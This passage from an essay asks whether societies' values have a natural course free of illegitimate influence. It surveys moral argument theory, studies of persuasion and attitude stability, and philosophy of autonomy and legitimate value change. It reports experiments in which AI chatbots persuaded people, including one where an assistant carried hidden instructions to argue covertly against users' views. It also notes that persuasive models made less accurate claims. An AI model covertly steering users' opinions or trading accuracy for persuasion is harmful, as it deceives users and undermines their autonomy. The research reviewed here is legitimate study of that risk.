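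These are strong relationships for social science, but the intervals are wide because there were few issues. Binding arguments had a correlation of −0.65, meaning that norms tended to move away from the side those arguments supported. When Strimling and colleagues repeatedly divided the societies into two random halves, the halves' patterns of change had correlations from 0.57 to 0.95. Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest advantage, at 0.57, and also rose fastest. The odds that a person considered homosexuality justifiable nearly doubled every ten years.

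Some predictions were also clearly wrong. Equal rights for legal immigrants had an advantage of 0.47, but support fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising migration gave people new worries that moral arguments do not capture. Parents beating their children had a disadvantage of 0.28, yet acceptance of it rose slightly across the 35 countries with data.

Forecasting is a harder test, because researchers cannot adjust a theory to results they have not seen. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, registered predictions before the release of the next General Social Survey, a long-running US poll. Their forecasts were only slightly more accurate than assuming no change, with a typical error of about 5.5 percentage points instead of 5.7. They got the direction of change right for 68% of 60 items, where guessing would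 get 50%, and explained 13% of the variation in how much opinions moved.

The period included the protests after the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol. After Strimling and colleagues excluded 14 items connected to those events, the forecasts got 76% of directions right and explained 39% of the variation. They had not planned that exclusion, and a theory of where values are heading cannot always exclude issues on which events have changed opinion. The pandemic also changed how the survey collected data and cut its response rate from 60% to 17%, which made accurate forecasting harder for any method.

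Direct evidence also supports the assumption about persuasion. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 Americans short arguments on nine issues, including military spending, health care and same-sex marriage. Arguments about care and fairness moved both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about loyalty, authority and tradition moved only conservatives. Strimling calls this a "built-in moral tilt" in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*. Participants' moral values were a better predictor of what would persuade them than their political affiliation was. However, earlier experiments of this kind gave mixed results, and this one measured reactions to short texts rather than change over decades.

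### Who supplies the arguments

In the model, opinions change only when people hear arguments. The initial speed of change is proportional to d × a, so how often people discuss an issue (d) matters as much as the advantage of its arguments (a). If people discuss an issue with an advantage of 0.2 three times as often as one with an advantage of 0.5, opinion on the first issue will initially move faster (0.6 against 0.5). Newspapers, parties and recommender systems all affect which issues people discuss. Eriksson and colleagues found that liberals who talked about politics more often were more likely to hold advantaged opinions, with the odds rising by a factor of 1.13 for each standard deviation of discussion frequency. Conservatives showed little such effect. The study could not measure the effect of which issues people discuss, because no data existed on how often they discussed each one.

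The model also assumes that people hear each side in proportion to its popularity. The following extension drops that assumption. Suppose a state broadcaster supplies all the arguments and gives the advantaged opinion only 20% of the airtime. Support among conservatives then settles at 20%. With a = 0.5, support among liberals settles at

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/3

Without the broadcaster, the same opinion would eventually have won over everyone. Ordinary conversation would weaken the broadcaster's effect, but the theory's equations do not support the claim that values move in the same direction whoever is broadcasting. The preregistered test offers little evidence on this because it excluded societies that strongly restrict freedom of speech and information. The analysis of all available data covered those societies but included no separate result on whether their norms followed the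 same course.

The theorists' main reply is that good arguments push constantly, whereas court rulings, politicians' speeches and other events have temporary effects, so the constant force should dominate over a long enough period. Their tests on past data fit this. For changes between 2010 and 2018, forecasts from argument advantage had a typical error of about 4.5 points, compared with 6.7 for assuming no change and 5.3 for extending past trends. The reply works well for a single speech or riot, but less well for a school curriculum or a media monopoly, which can also push in one direction for decades.

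### One direction or several

The strength of the pull also varies between societies. In data on 48 of them, people everywhere relied more on harm and fairness than on binding concerns, but by very different margins. Where the margin was larger, norms had already moved further in the advantaged direction when the surveys began, and they then moved faster. Strimling and colleagues predicted both results, so the variation supports their theory. It gives less support to the idea that human nature sets the direction of change, because the margin may itself have historical causes, such as markets and family structure. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) treats the priority people give to the two kinds of concern as changeable, and cites theories in which such shifts have social causes, including the worldwide spread of cultural scripts.

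That spread could also explain why so many societies have changed in similar ways. According to world society theory, a global elite promotes certain norms and governments adopt them to gain legitimacy, so the shared direction would come from a shared influence. Strimling and colleagues answer that they know of no rival theory that has predicted which norms will change and how fast. This is a good reason to prefer their theory for forecasting, but the two explanations are compatible, since an elite might succeed best with norms that are easy to defend.

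The historical record does not show steady movement in one direction. Jetter (2025), in *On the post-Enlightenment evolution of moral universalism*, searched 15 million books published between 1800 and 2000 and found that morally universal language declined markedly in American and British English, French, Spanish, German and Italian. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2019) reports that moral language about harm became less prominent from 1900 to the 1970s, then rose steeply from about 1980. The international surveys therefore began just as harm was becoming more prominent. Word counts are an indirect measure of values, and Strimling and colleagues present their theory as an account of contemporary change. Still, researchers have measured the pull they describe over only a few decades, so it may reflect conditions in that period rather than human psychology in general.

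The arguments may not be fixed either. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (2026) uses twelve studies to trace moral disagreement to different assumptions about who is especially vulnerable. In one study of 932 people, described in PsyPost's *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, liberals saw the environment and marginalised groups as more vulnerable than conservatives did, while conservatives saw more vulnerability in the divine and in powerful people, such as police officers. Even if everyone cares about harm, a campaign that changes whom the public regards as a victim could change which side arguments about harm favour. Defenders of the theory can point out that liberals and conservatives largely agree about which arguments fit which opinion, but their agreement about today's arguments doesn't show that the same arguments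 will be available in fifty years.

Attraction theorists such as Claidière and colleagues say that a form may be an attractor in one population and not in another. For example, shamanism gives drug-induced visions a meaning, and the visions seem to confirm the shaman's powers, so a society with either shamanism or hallucinogenic drugs is more likely to keep the other. Allowing for local attractors makes the theory more realistic, but it also means that a government or company can create an attractor by building an institution. Acerbi and Mesoudi object that this broad definition of "attraction" covers any directional change in culture. They would limit the term to cases where people mainly reconstruct what they learn. That would leave out much of how norms spread, but the broad definition cannot be used to separate natural change from other change.

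Even a tendency that all humans share could lead to bad values. In some versions of the contamination game, children choose one classmate as the source of the pollution and shun them. Morin reports a hypothesis by the anthropologist Lawrence Hirschfeld that the game draws on the same mental mechanisms as race and caste prejudice. If Hirschfeld is right, it is as reasonable to call those prejudices natural as it is to call clean table manners natural. Similarly, moral argument theory predicts which opinions will spread, but an opinion can spread without being right. Conservatives could accept every correlation in the surveys and still see the tilt as a defect in public debate, because half the population ignores arguments that conservatives consider sound.

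## The view that people hold a core of values that influence barely moves

Moral argument theory assumes that people sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Much of the research on persuasion suggests that such changes rarely last, which offers another way to define a baseline. If adults resist most attempts to influence them, the values they keep are their own in a useful sense, and a society's natural course is the one those values produce. This definition only requires that people's values are hard to change now, even if other people helped shape them earlier.

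### Epistemic vigilance

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) gives a reason to expect resistance to influence. People depend heavily on what others tell them, but speakers often gain by misleading their listeners. If listeners believed everything, communication would soon stop benefiting them. Sperber and colleagues therefore argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms, called epistemic vigilance, for judging what they hear. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide but also watch where others are going, mostly without being aware of it.

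Listeners judge what they are told partly by its source. A reliable informant must have the right information (competence) and intend to share it (benevolence). Both can depend on the occasion. For example, Joan may be a good guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who are well-meaning and have been accurate before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest person will say something false. However, even trained adults are bad at detecting lies, including those of three-year-olds, from the speaker's manner.

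Listeners also judge the content. Understanding a statement brings related beliefs to mind, so listeners easily notice when it contradicts them. If you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22, you must either doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor, because becoming a doctor takes many years. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest revision that restores consistency. People should then give up weakly held beliefs before entrenched ones, roughly as a stable core would require.

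Some psychologists think that people believe first and check later. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants made-up statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the "false" signal tended to remember the statement as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. In later experiments with statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. This is a good defence of the view that people are vigilant, but it also implies that they check less carefully when a subject doesn't interest them, and many political subjects don't.

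Too much vigilance would also make culture useless. Latin American cooks prepared maize in a way that prevented pellagra, though nobody yet knew why it worked. A newcomer who refused to copy them without an explanation might have developed the disease. People have to accept many practices on trust, and they can pick up values along with the practices.

Vigilance also protects beliefs regardless of where they came from. The medieval serf described by Rigoli and Lennon learned from his lord and neighbours to value obedience. If a preacher told him that all men were equal, he would check the claim against what he already believed and might well reject it. His vigilance would explain why his values were stable, but they would still be the product of the lord's influence.

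The theory also allows for people to be persuaded. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning exists mainly to let speakers convince listeners who won't take their word for something, and to let listeners judge the arguments. A vigilant person should therefore change their mind when a credible source gives them good reasons.

### What campaigns achieve

American election campaigns are a demanding test of persuasion because they spend heavily and researchers can randomise which voters the campaigns contact. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine studies of their own. In their randomised experiments, a canvassing organisation first enrolled voters in an online survey about many subjects. Canvassers then visited them with either a persuasive message about the candidates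 or an unrelated placebo message. The organisation later surveyed everyone the canvassers had reached.

Kalla and Broockman estimated from existing experiments that contact within two months of a general election persuaded about 1 voter in 800, or 1 in 175 on the most optimistic reading. Their own experiments in that period found no sign of persuasion, with an average effect of −0.005 standard deviations and a standard error of 0.020. Incompetent canvassing is an unlikely explanation, because the organisation that did the canvassing had raised support for its candidate in Philadelphia's 2015 mayoral primary by about 11 percentage points.

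In the 2016 Ohio Senate race, canvassing that began in late August raised support for the Democratic candidate by about six points, but the effect on the same voters had disappeared by election day. Canvassing closer to the election had no effect even at first.

Television advertisements did little better. For *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. Participants watched one or two of that week's political advertisements, or one for car insurance, before answering a short survey. On average, a political advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Voting intentions moved by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly, so the small average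 does not seem to hide large effects on particular groups. According to a later *Errata*, the largest positive effect in any week was 0.43 points, but with only 1,000 or 2,000 people in each week's sample, a few large estimates were likely by chance.

These results are strong evidence about candidates but weaker evidence for a core of values. Kalla and Broockman attribute the zero effect largely to party labels, which most voters use to decide whom to support, and to news coverage that has already supplied the arguments. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where no party label appeared. Ballot measures are closer to questions about collective values than candidate elections are, because people vote on a policy instead of choosing between two politicians.

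The experiments also measure the effect of one more message. A voter who has followed the news for months may learn nothing from a canvasser, but that news may have shaped their views. Kalla and Broockman accept that a whole campaign could have cumulative effects that don't show up in tests of a single contact. The same problem is much larger for values, because people hear messages about family, religion and money all their lives.

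### How settled adults are

Surveys that repeatedly question the same people capture the effects of everything that happens to them between interviews. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) examined 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour, including views on abortion, race, gender roles and religion. They used data from the General Social Survey, which interviewed groups of American adults three times over four years between 2006 and 2014.

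They wanted to separate lasting change from passing moods and careless answers. Suppose someone opposes a policy in the first interview and supports it in the second. If the change is real and lasting, the second answer is the best guide to the third. If the person has a settled view and one answer was a temporary departure from it, the first two answers are equally good guides. With y₁, y₂ and y₃ for the three answers, the model is:

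expected y₃ = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here β measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one, and φ is the share of that prediction that comes from the second answer. A φ of 0.5 indicates settled views, and a φ near 1 indicates that people's views change and stay changed.

Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change in 75 of the 183 measures, about 40%. Most estimates of φ lay between 0.5 and 0.6. In one example, 2,259 people said in three interviews whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after rape, and 257 changed their answer between the first two. If all these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about 129 people would have repeated their new answer in the third interview. Instead, 147 did, and Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. This count is probably too low. If x people changed permanently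 and the other switchers split evenly, then x + (257 − x)/2 = 147, which gives x = 37, or 1.6% of the sample. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, lasting change occurred in under 1% of people on most measures and in no more than 5% on any measure, so even doubling those figures would leave most adults with no lasting change.

The exceptions include some questions on which only people aged 30 or under made lasting changes. People also made lasting changes on all six questions about gay rights, in a period when Barack Obama, other leading Democrats and some Republican leaders came to support same-sex marriage. Kiley and Vaisey think the prominence of the issue made more people than usual open to revising their views. Attitudes that look settled may stay that way only while the surrounding debate stays the same.

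The study can show that people rarely change their positions relative to one another, but it can't rule out an influence that moves everyone together. If a new medium moved every American one point in the same direction on a seven-point scale, the constant α would absorb the shift and φ would stay the same. Someone worried about a widely used AI system would particularly want to detect that kind of influence.

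Four years is also a short part of a life. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) used six long-running panel surveys and found that adults do make lasting changes, but they are small compared with the stable differences between people.

A society's values can change even if no adult's do. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey attribute much cultural change to younger generations replacing older ones. Suppose that adulthood lasts 60 years, that each generation is the same size, and that 20% of the people who die hold some view while 80% of new adults do. Support then rises by one percentage point a year without anyone changing their mind. The direction of change depends on what influenced people when they were young,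 including their schools. Adult stability makes that early influence more important, because adults seldom undo it, but it doesn't show whether the influence was legitimate.

### Conversations with AI

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer a person's objections, and the largest experiments on AI persuasion found effects well above those of campaign advertising. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement with a position on it before and after. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

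Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's opinions 2.9 percentage points (41%) more than reading a 200-word message the same model had written. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points (52%). These figures imply that a message moved people by about 7 points and a conversation by about 10. A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained.

The models persuaded people mainly with information. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average. These results fit the idea that vigilant listeners respond to reasons, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Participants' checks evidently did not protect them well enough. When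 told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, far more than most people could verify in nine minutes.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders and follows up 2,782 people 5 to 10 months after their conversations. By then, 14% of the AI's original effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

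All these participants had agreed to a conversation that someone else had designed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a general-purpose assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the topic could come up naturally. Other participants had an ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

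The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these shifts would have amounted to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The hidden campaign had few opportunities because basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of its members never encountered it. This was despite Velez and colleagues adding economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. When the assistant raised the subject, it typically devoted about 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

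This is the best recent evidence that defenders of a stable core have, because it shows that people's ordinary interests shield them from much persuasion. Participants also noticed some of the bias and became less willing to keep using the assistant. But the open conversation shows that the same population's opinions could move considerably. They were protected mostly by low exposure, which a company could increase by raising political subjects more often, at the risk of driving users away.

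None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how far the effects of repeated conversations would add up. If an effect that falls to 40% in one month kept shrinking at that rate, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months, but the 2026 follow-up found 14%. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that part of a shift fades quickly and part remains. If one conversation a month moved someone by 1 point and 14% of each shift were permanent, the person would move about 1.7 points in a year and 17 in ten years. Repetition would probably weaken the effect, and Velez and colleagues saw no clear growth over eight weeks of brief mentions.

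### Opinions and basic values

An opinion can change while the values behind it stay the same. Someone who cares about poverty may oppose a basic income because they think it would discourage work, then support it after reading evidence that it wouldn't. The largest AI experiments measured opinions like this one, so they don't refute the idea of a stable core of values. For the same reason, the failure of campaign advertisements doesn't confirm it.

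| Study | What it measured | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Coppock and colleagues | Candidate ratings and voting intentions | Minutes |
| Kalla and Broockman | Support for candidates | A few months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions on 707 political issues | One month |
| Velez and colleagues | Opinion on basic income | Eight weeks |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Attitudes discussed in the conversations | Ten months |
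| Kiley and Vaisey | Attitudes, beliefs and behaviour | Four years |

The measures used by Kiley and Vaisey come closest to collective values, since they include sexual morality and whether children should obey or think for themselves. But they also include confidence in banks and visits to bars, so basic values need separate study. In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed the basic values of 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 between 2008 and 2019. They found few differences between generations, so basic values may change less than opinions do as younger people replace older ones. This gives some support to the idea of a core, though the data cover only one country over 11 years. The experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Teng and colleagues found that chatbots shifted value priorities or moral judgements, but over two weeks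 at most.

### A core as a baseline

A stable core would be most useful in practice as a warning system. A developer could record people's values before releasing an assistant and question the same people every year. Lasting change is normally rare among adults, so a large and persistent shift would deserve investigation. The developer would need to compare average answers as well as individuals' relative positions, to detect an influence that moved everyone together. Such a system would also have flagged the shift in attitudes toward gay rights between 2006 and 2014, so it could detect unusual change but not show whether the change was the public's own.

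A core is less useful for determining how values would have changed without influence. It describes what people hold at one time, and using it as the standard would mean judging today's Americans partly by the views of 1972. After several decades, most of the population is made up of people who had no settled values when the period began. Predicting what they would have valued requires a theory of how children and young adults form their values, and the stability of older people's values doesn't explain that.

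Resistance to influence is also a poor test of whether a value is someone's own. After 20 years as a committed conspiracy theorist, Bob might reject every argument against his beliefs, and his answers would be as stable as anyone's. By this test, the more thoroughly an influence changed someone's values, the more authentic those values would appear. Beliefs that a government instilled in children through indoctrination would even appear more authentic than beliefs it persuaded adults to adopt, because the children's beliefs would probably last longer.

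## The view that no one has values free of influence

If childhood indoctrination can produce the values that adults defend most firmly, then how firmly people defend a value does not show whether it is their own. Some philosophers go further and argue that nothing could identify values free of all outside influence, because such values are impossible. They consider the absolute sense of "uninfluenced" incoherent, since a person without any influences would have no way to prefer one thing to another.

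### A regress of standards

Consider an invented case. Ruth grew up in a small religious farming community that keeps apart from its neighbours. Its school ends at 14 and teaches modesty, hard work and obedience to the elders. Ruth is now 30, has read few books from outside, and believes in all three. To find her uninfluenced values, we would have to imagine removing the school, the elders and her parents, and then letting her choose. The argument that this makes no sense has six steps:

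1. To choose a value, a person needs some standard for preferring it to the alternatives.
2. If the person also chose that standard, they needed an earlier standard to choose it by.
3. A human life is finite, so the series begins with a standard that the person did not choose.
4. People get their first standards from others, mainly from those who bring them up.
5. Removing every outside influence would therefore remove the first standards, along with every later choice that depended on them.
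6. So a self without influence has nothing to choose with, and there are no values that it would have chosen.

Ruth might say that she chose modesty for herself after seeing vanity spoil several friendships. But then she already valued friendship, and we can ask where that value came from. The philosopher Galen Strawson used a similar regress to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for the way they are, because that would take an infinite series of choices. Philosophers of autonomy face the same difficulty, which *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005) treats as a problem of infinite regresses and finite selves. The regress would not start if people could commit to a value for no reason. Perhaps they can, but a commitment that could just as easily have gone the other way looks more like a coin toss than the choice of an authentic self.

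In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) adapts Strawson's argument into a dilemma about changing oneself. If my new values follow from my old ones, I am only working out the implications of who I already was. If they don't, I have changed, but I did not bring about the change myself. Callard answers that earlier values can also depend on later ones, because a person can act for the sake of a value they are still trying to acquire. For example, a student might work at appreciating difficult music because she senses that it has something to offer. This is a plausible account of how people develop, but it does not supply an uninfluenced starting point, since the student had to hear the music somewhere and probably knew people who loved it.

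### Where the first standards come from

The fourth step draws on the communitarians, political philosophers who criticised liberal theory in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Atomism*, Charles Taylor (1985) examines doctrines that treat society as something individuals set up to serve their own ends. These doctrines start from the free individual, but Taylor argues that this individual is a product of a particular civilisation. Children learn to think of themselves as choosers only where families, schools and laws encourage them to.

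Michael Sandel made a related criticism in *The Procedural Republic and the Unencumbered Self* (1984), reprinted in Farrelly's *Contemporary Political Theory* (2004). The "unencumbered self" exists before its purposes and at a distance from all of them, so no commitment could define it. Sandel thinks John Rawls's theory of justice needs such a self. Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own wealth, talents or idea of a good life. Sandel replies that someone with no defining attachments would be "wholly without character, without moral depth", rather than ideally free. He argues that people can step back from their history and reflect on it, but never get completely outside it.

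This is a doubtful reading of Rawls. *Reassessing the Self* (2025) argues that Sandel confuses a hypothetical choice with Rawls's view of actual persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism* adds that Rawls paid close attention to the social conditions in which people acquire a sense of justice. Rawls's thought experiment even supports the regress argument. His imaginary choosers could not have chosen anything without some aims, so he had them want "primary goods" such as liberties and income, which are useful for almost any plan of life.

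Immanuel Kant offers a more serious challenge. He held that people who act on desires given to them by nature or circumstance are not really governing themselves, and he looked for a moral law based on reason alone. If reason could supply a standard without help from anyone, the fourth step would fail. But as Sandel explains, Kant's moral law is not up to each individual, because it comes from a capacity that all rational beings share. Even if Kant was right, his method would give the same law to Ruth, a medieval serf and a Californian, so it could not show how one society's values would have developed if left alone.

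Biology also complicates the fourth step. Infants have likes and dislikes that nobody taught them, and if attraction theorists are right, shared dispositions such as disgust keep shaping what people learn. So some of the first standards come from genes and not from other people. This weakens the argument only somewhat, because inborn dispositions are far too general to settle what Ruth would think about obedience or lending money at interest. A child who grew up with no human contact would still have these dispositions but lack the language needed to hold most moral views.

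### From individuals to collectives

The argument about persons does not automatically apply to societies. Ruth's parents are an outside influence on her but not on her community. An isolated people could in principle have values uninfluenced by foreigners, so the absolute sense seems at first coherent for a collective.

The idea of uninfluenced collective values is coherent only if influence within the group doesn't count, but excluding only foreign influence is a bad standard. The lord who taught his serfs to obey belonged to their society, as does a government that indoctrinates its own schoolchildren, so both would be acceptable. If we also exclude members' influence on one another, the regress returns in a stronger form, because a society's norms consist partly of what its members expect of each other. Without mutual influence, there would be only individuals with inborn dispositions,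 and no collective values.

*AI models inherently alter "human values"*, an essay on an online forum, makes this point by drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom. People form their attitudes in response to shared norms, and they change those norms a little each time they apply them. For example, someone who has stolen food for a starving family brings that experience to the next argument about theft. The essay concludes that any statement of human values, by a person or a machine, reshapes them. If so, a developer who surveys the public about its values slightly influences those values by choosing the questions. The warning is reasonable, though such effects may often be tiny.

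The essay also claims that archery videos create as much of a feedback loop as authoritarian propaganda. This doesn't follow, because even if both influence the viewer, they can differ in how strongly they do so, whether they deceive, and how easily the viewer can turn away. A company could use the same reasoning to excuse anything it did to its users, by saying that someone would have influenced them anyway.

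*Does Basing Rights on Autonomy Imply Obligations of Political Allegiance?* (2010) sets out Taylor's argument that people who base rights on the capacity for autonomy must think it obligatory to develop that capacity in themselves and others. Since most people can develop it only in a certain kind of society, Taylor concludes that there is also a duty to sustain one. Winter, in *Reimagining Democratic Theory for Social Individuals*, similarly asks democratic theorists to attend to the conditions that produce citizens capable of governing themselves. Both positions count against treating non-interference as neutral. If a government closed every school to avoid influencing children, their values would not become more their own, and many of them would be less able to question what their parents told them.

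### Unchosen values that are still one's own

Most liberal philosophers accept that people don't create their values from nothing. In a reply summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Will Kymlicka agrees that culture supplies the range of things worth doing, and says that what matters is being able to re-examine any particular aim. Ruth can judge obedience by her standards of fairness, and later judge those standards by what she has learned about kindness. She can examine each of her values this way, though not all of them at once. Communitarians answer that some attachments are so deep that a person would be disoriented without them. That may be true of a few attachments, but it doesn't show that people can't revise the rest.

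The collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000), edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, develops a similar position from feminist philosophy. Its contributors treat people as socially formed but keep autonomy as an ideal. Other people give us the abilities that autonomy requires, such as trust in our own judgement, and can also damage them. Mackenzie argues in her chapter that people's ability to imagine living differently depends on the images their culture provides. If Ruth has never met a woman who was a doctor, her lack of interest in medicine is weak evidence of what she would want if she could picture herself as one.

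*Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* points out that "autonomy" is a metaphor taken from politics, where it means freedom from rule by external forces. The metaphor suits this reply better than it suits the absolute sense. A former colony can govern itself even though its borders, official language and legal system came from the colonial power, because its citizens can now change them.

If all values have outside sources, the useful question is which ways of acquiring them are acceptable. Philosophers have proposed several tests, which give different results for Ruth.

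### Adaptive preferences

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster analysed the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster held that people form an adaptive preference when they downgrade an option because it is unavailable, without being aware that they are doing so. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have. Suppose Ruth's sister Naomi wanted to become a nurse, the elders refused, and within a year she came to believe that work outside the community was vain. Her new belief looks like an adaptive preference. If the elders lifted the ban and Naomi soon wanted to be a nurse again, her contempt for outside work was probably a way of coping.

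Elster's test works for Naomi but not for Ruth, who never wanted the forbidden thing. The more completely a community hides an option, the less often its members will have to talk themselves out of wanting it. Elster adds a condition that helps. If someone is free either to do a thing or not to do it, necessity cannot explain why they want to do it. So if Ruth had the money, schooling and contacts to leave, and still wanted to stay, we could at least rule out that she had merely adjusted to having no choice.

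Martha Nussbaum focuses on what people are able to do and be, and much less on how they came to want what they want. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for less pay than the men and seemed to accept this as the way things were. Nussbaum argues that such acceptance does not make an arrangement just, and proposes a list of central capabilities that every society should secure, including bodily integrity, practical reason and some control over one's surroundings. By this standard, ending Ruth's schooling at 14 may wrong her however contented she is. Nussbaum wants to protect the opportunity rather than its use. A person with plenty of food may choose to fast, and an educated Ruth could choose to stay on the farm.

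This handles Ruth's case better than Elster's test does, but someone has to justify the list, and the elders would dispute it. Defenders of a natural baseline hoped to avoid such disputes.

### Judging the history of a value

John Christman tries to define autonomy without relying on a list of goods. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), he proposed that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development when they attended to it, or would not have resisted if they had. The person must also be minimally rational, and their lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asked instead whether the person would feel alienated from the value after reflecting on how they came to have it.

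Ruth might learn exactly how the school taught her to obey and feel no alienation. But she may be judging her upbringing by the standards it gave her, which include deference to the people who run the school. Christman's condition about reflection is meant to deal with this. Ruth's approval counts for little if teachers punished pupils who asked questions, and for more if they answered honestly and she agreed with them. The test depends on whether she learned to reflect, which an observer can investigate without imagining a Ruth whom nobody had taught. However, a community can also discourage doubt gently, through affection and the fear of disappointing people, and it is unclear when this begins to inhibit reflection.

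### Legitimate value change

Nora Ammann applies similar ideas to AI. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) starts from the claim that values are malleable. Ammann's wider argument is that some changes to values are legitimate and others are not. Legitimacy here depends on how a change came about, not on whether the new values are better. Ammann borrows the term from political philosophy, where it applies to the procedures of institutions, so it extends fairly easily from individuals to societies.

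Three people who come to love jazz illustrate the idea. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, goes to concerts for several weeks, and learns to enjoy them. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender system supplies a stream of jazz videos, and then becomes obsessed. All three acquire the same value, partly through outside influence. Ammann finds Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, because Daniel directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any time. Finley's case is mixed, because nobody coerced Finley, but Finley received the videos passively and they served the platform's commercial interests.

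For Ruth, the test is whether she could have changed course. As a small child she could not, but neither could any other child, and Ammann says the account still has to deal with parenting and education. The test is more useful for the years since. If Ruth could have borrowed books, argued with the elders or spent a year in the city without losing her family, her continued loyalty is partly her own doing. If the elders expel anyone who leaves for a week, she has had little chance to correct a mistake.

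Ammann also describes how people can lose the ability to change, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of "value collapse". Values direct attention, so when an institution replaces a rich value with an explicit measure, people attend to what the measure captures and stop noticing the rest. Students who pursue a high grade average may neglect curiosity or wisdom, which grades measure poorly. They then miss the experiences that might have led them to correct the measure. An AI assistant could have the same effect on a man who asks it for a new hobby if it searched only for activities that fit his existing values.

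This adds a danger that a measure of distance from existing values would miss, because such an assistant might leave its user's values unchanged while preventing him from finding something new to care about. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* therefore asks for AI systems that neither cause illegitimate change nor prevent legitimate change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a related difficulty for systems that simply match preferences, since it is unclear what matching means once a person's preferences change.

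Legitimacy cannot depend only on the ability to change course. Becoming a parent changes people's values and is very hard to reverse, yet many parents chose it freely and are glad they did. Ammann accepts that a strict standard would sometimes block good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, but thinks the protection is worth that loss. The account also can't predict where a society's values would go. It can rule out some ways of changing, but several legitimate ones may lead to different values, so it does not identify a single natural course.

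### Removing one influence

The regress refutes the idea that people have a set of values they would hold without any outside influence. It also refutes the collective version, in which a society's true values are those its members would hold if they did not influence each other. It does not apply to the relative sense, because comparing Ruth with similar people who never used a particular chatbot does not require a self with no basis for choosing.

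However, a series of such comparisons cannot lead back to an uninfluenced Ruth. Suppose she rates the importance of obedience at 8 out of 10, and would rate it at 2 if either her parents or her school had not taught it, because the lesson took hold only when both repeated it. Removing either influence lowers her rating by 6 points. Each figure is correct on its own, but together they come to 12 points, more than the 8 she started with. The effects of influences overlap whenever they depend on one another, so nobody can subtract them one at a time and treat what remains as Ruth's own values.

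## The view that "natural" means many competing influences

Nobody can separate the influences on Ruth from one another, so some defenders of natural change ask instead who was in control. On this view, someone who calls the growing acceptance of divorce natural means that the change had many independent sources, that none of these could settle the outcome, and that people could challenge each of them. They rarely mean that nobody influenced anyone's opinion of divorce.

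### Mill on the diversity of Europe

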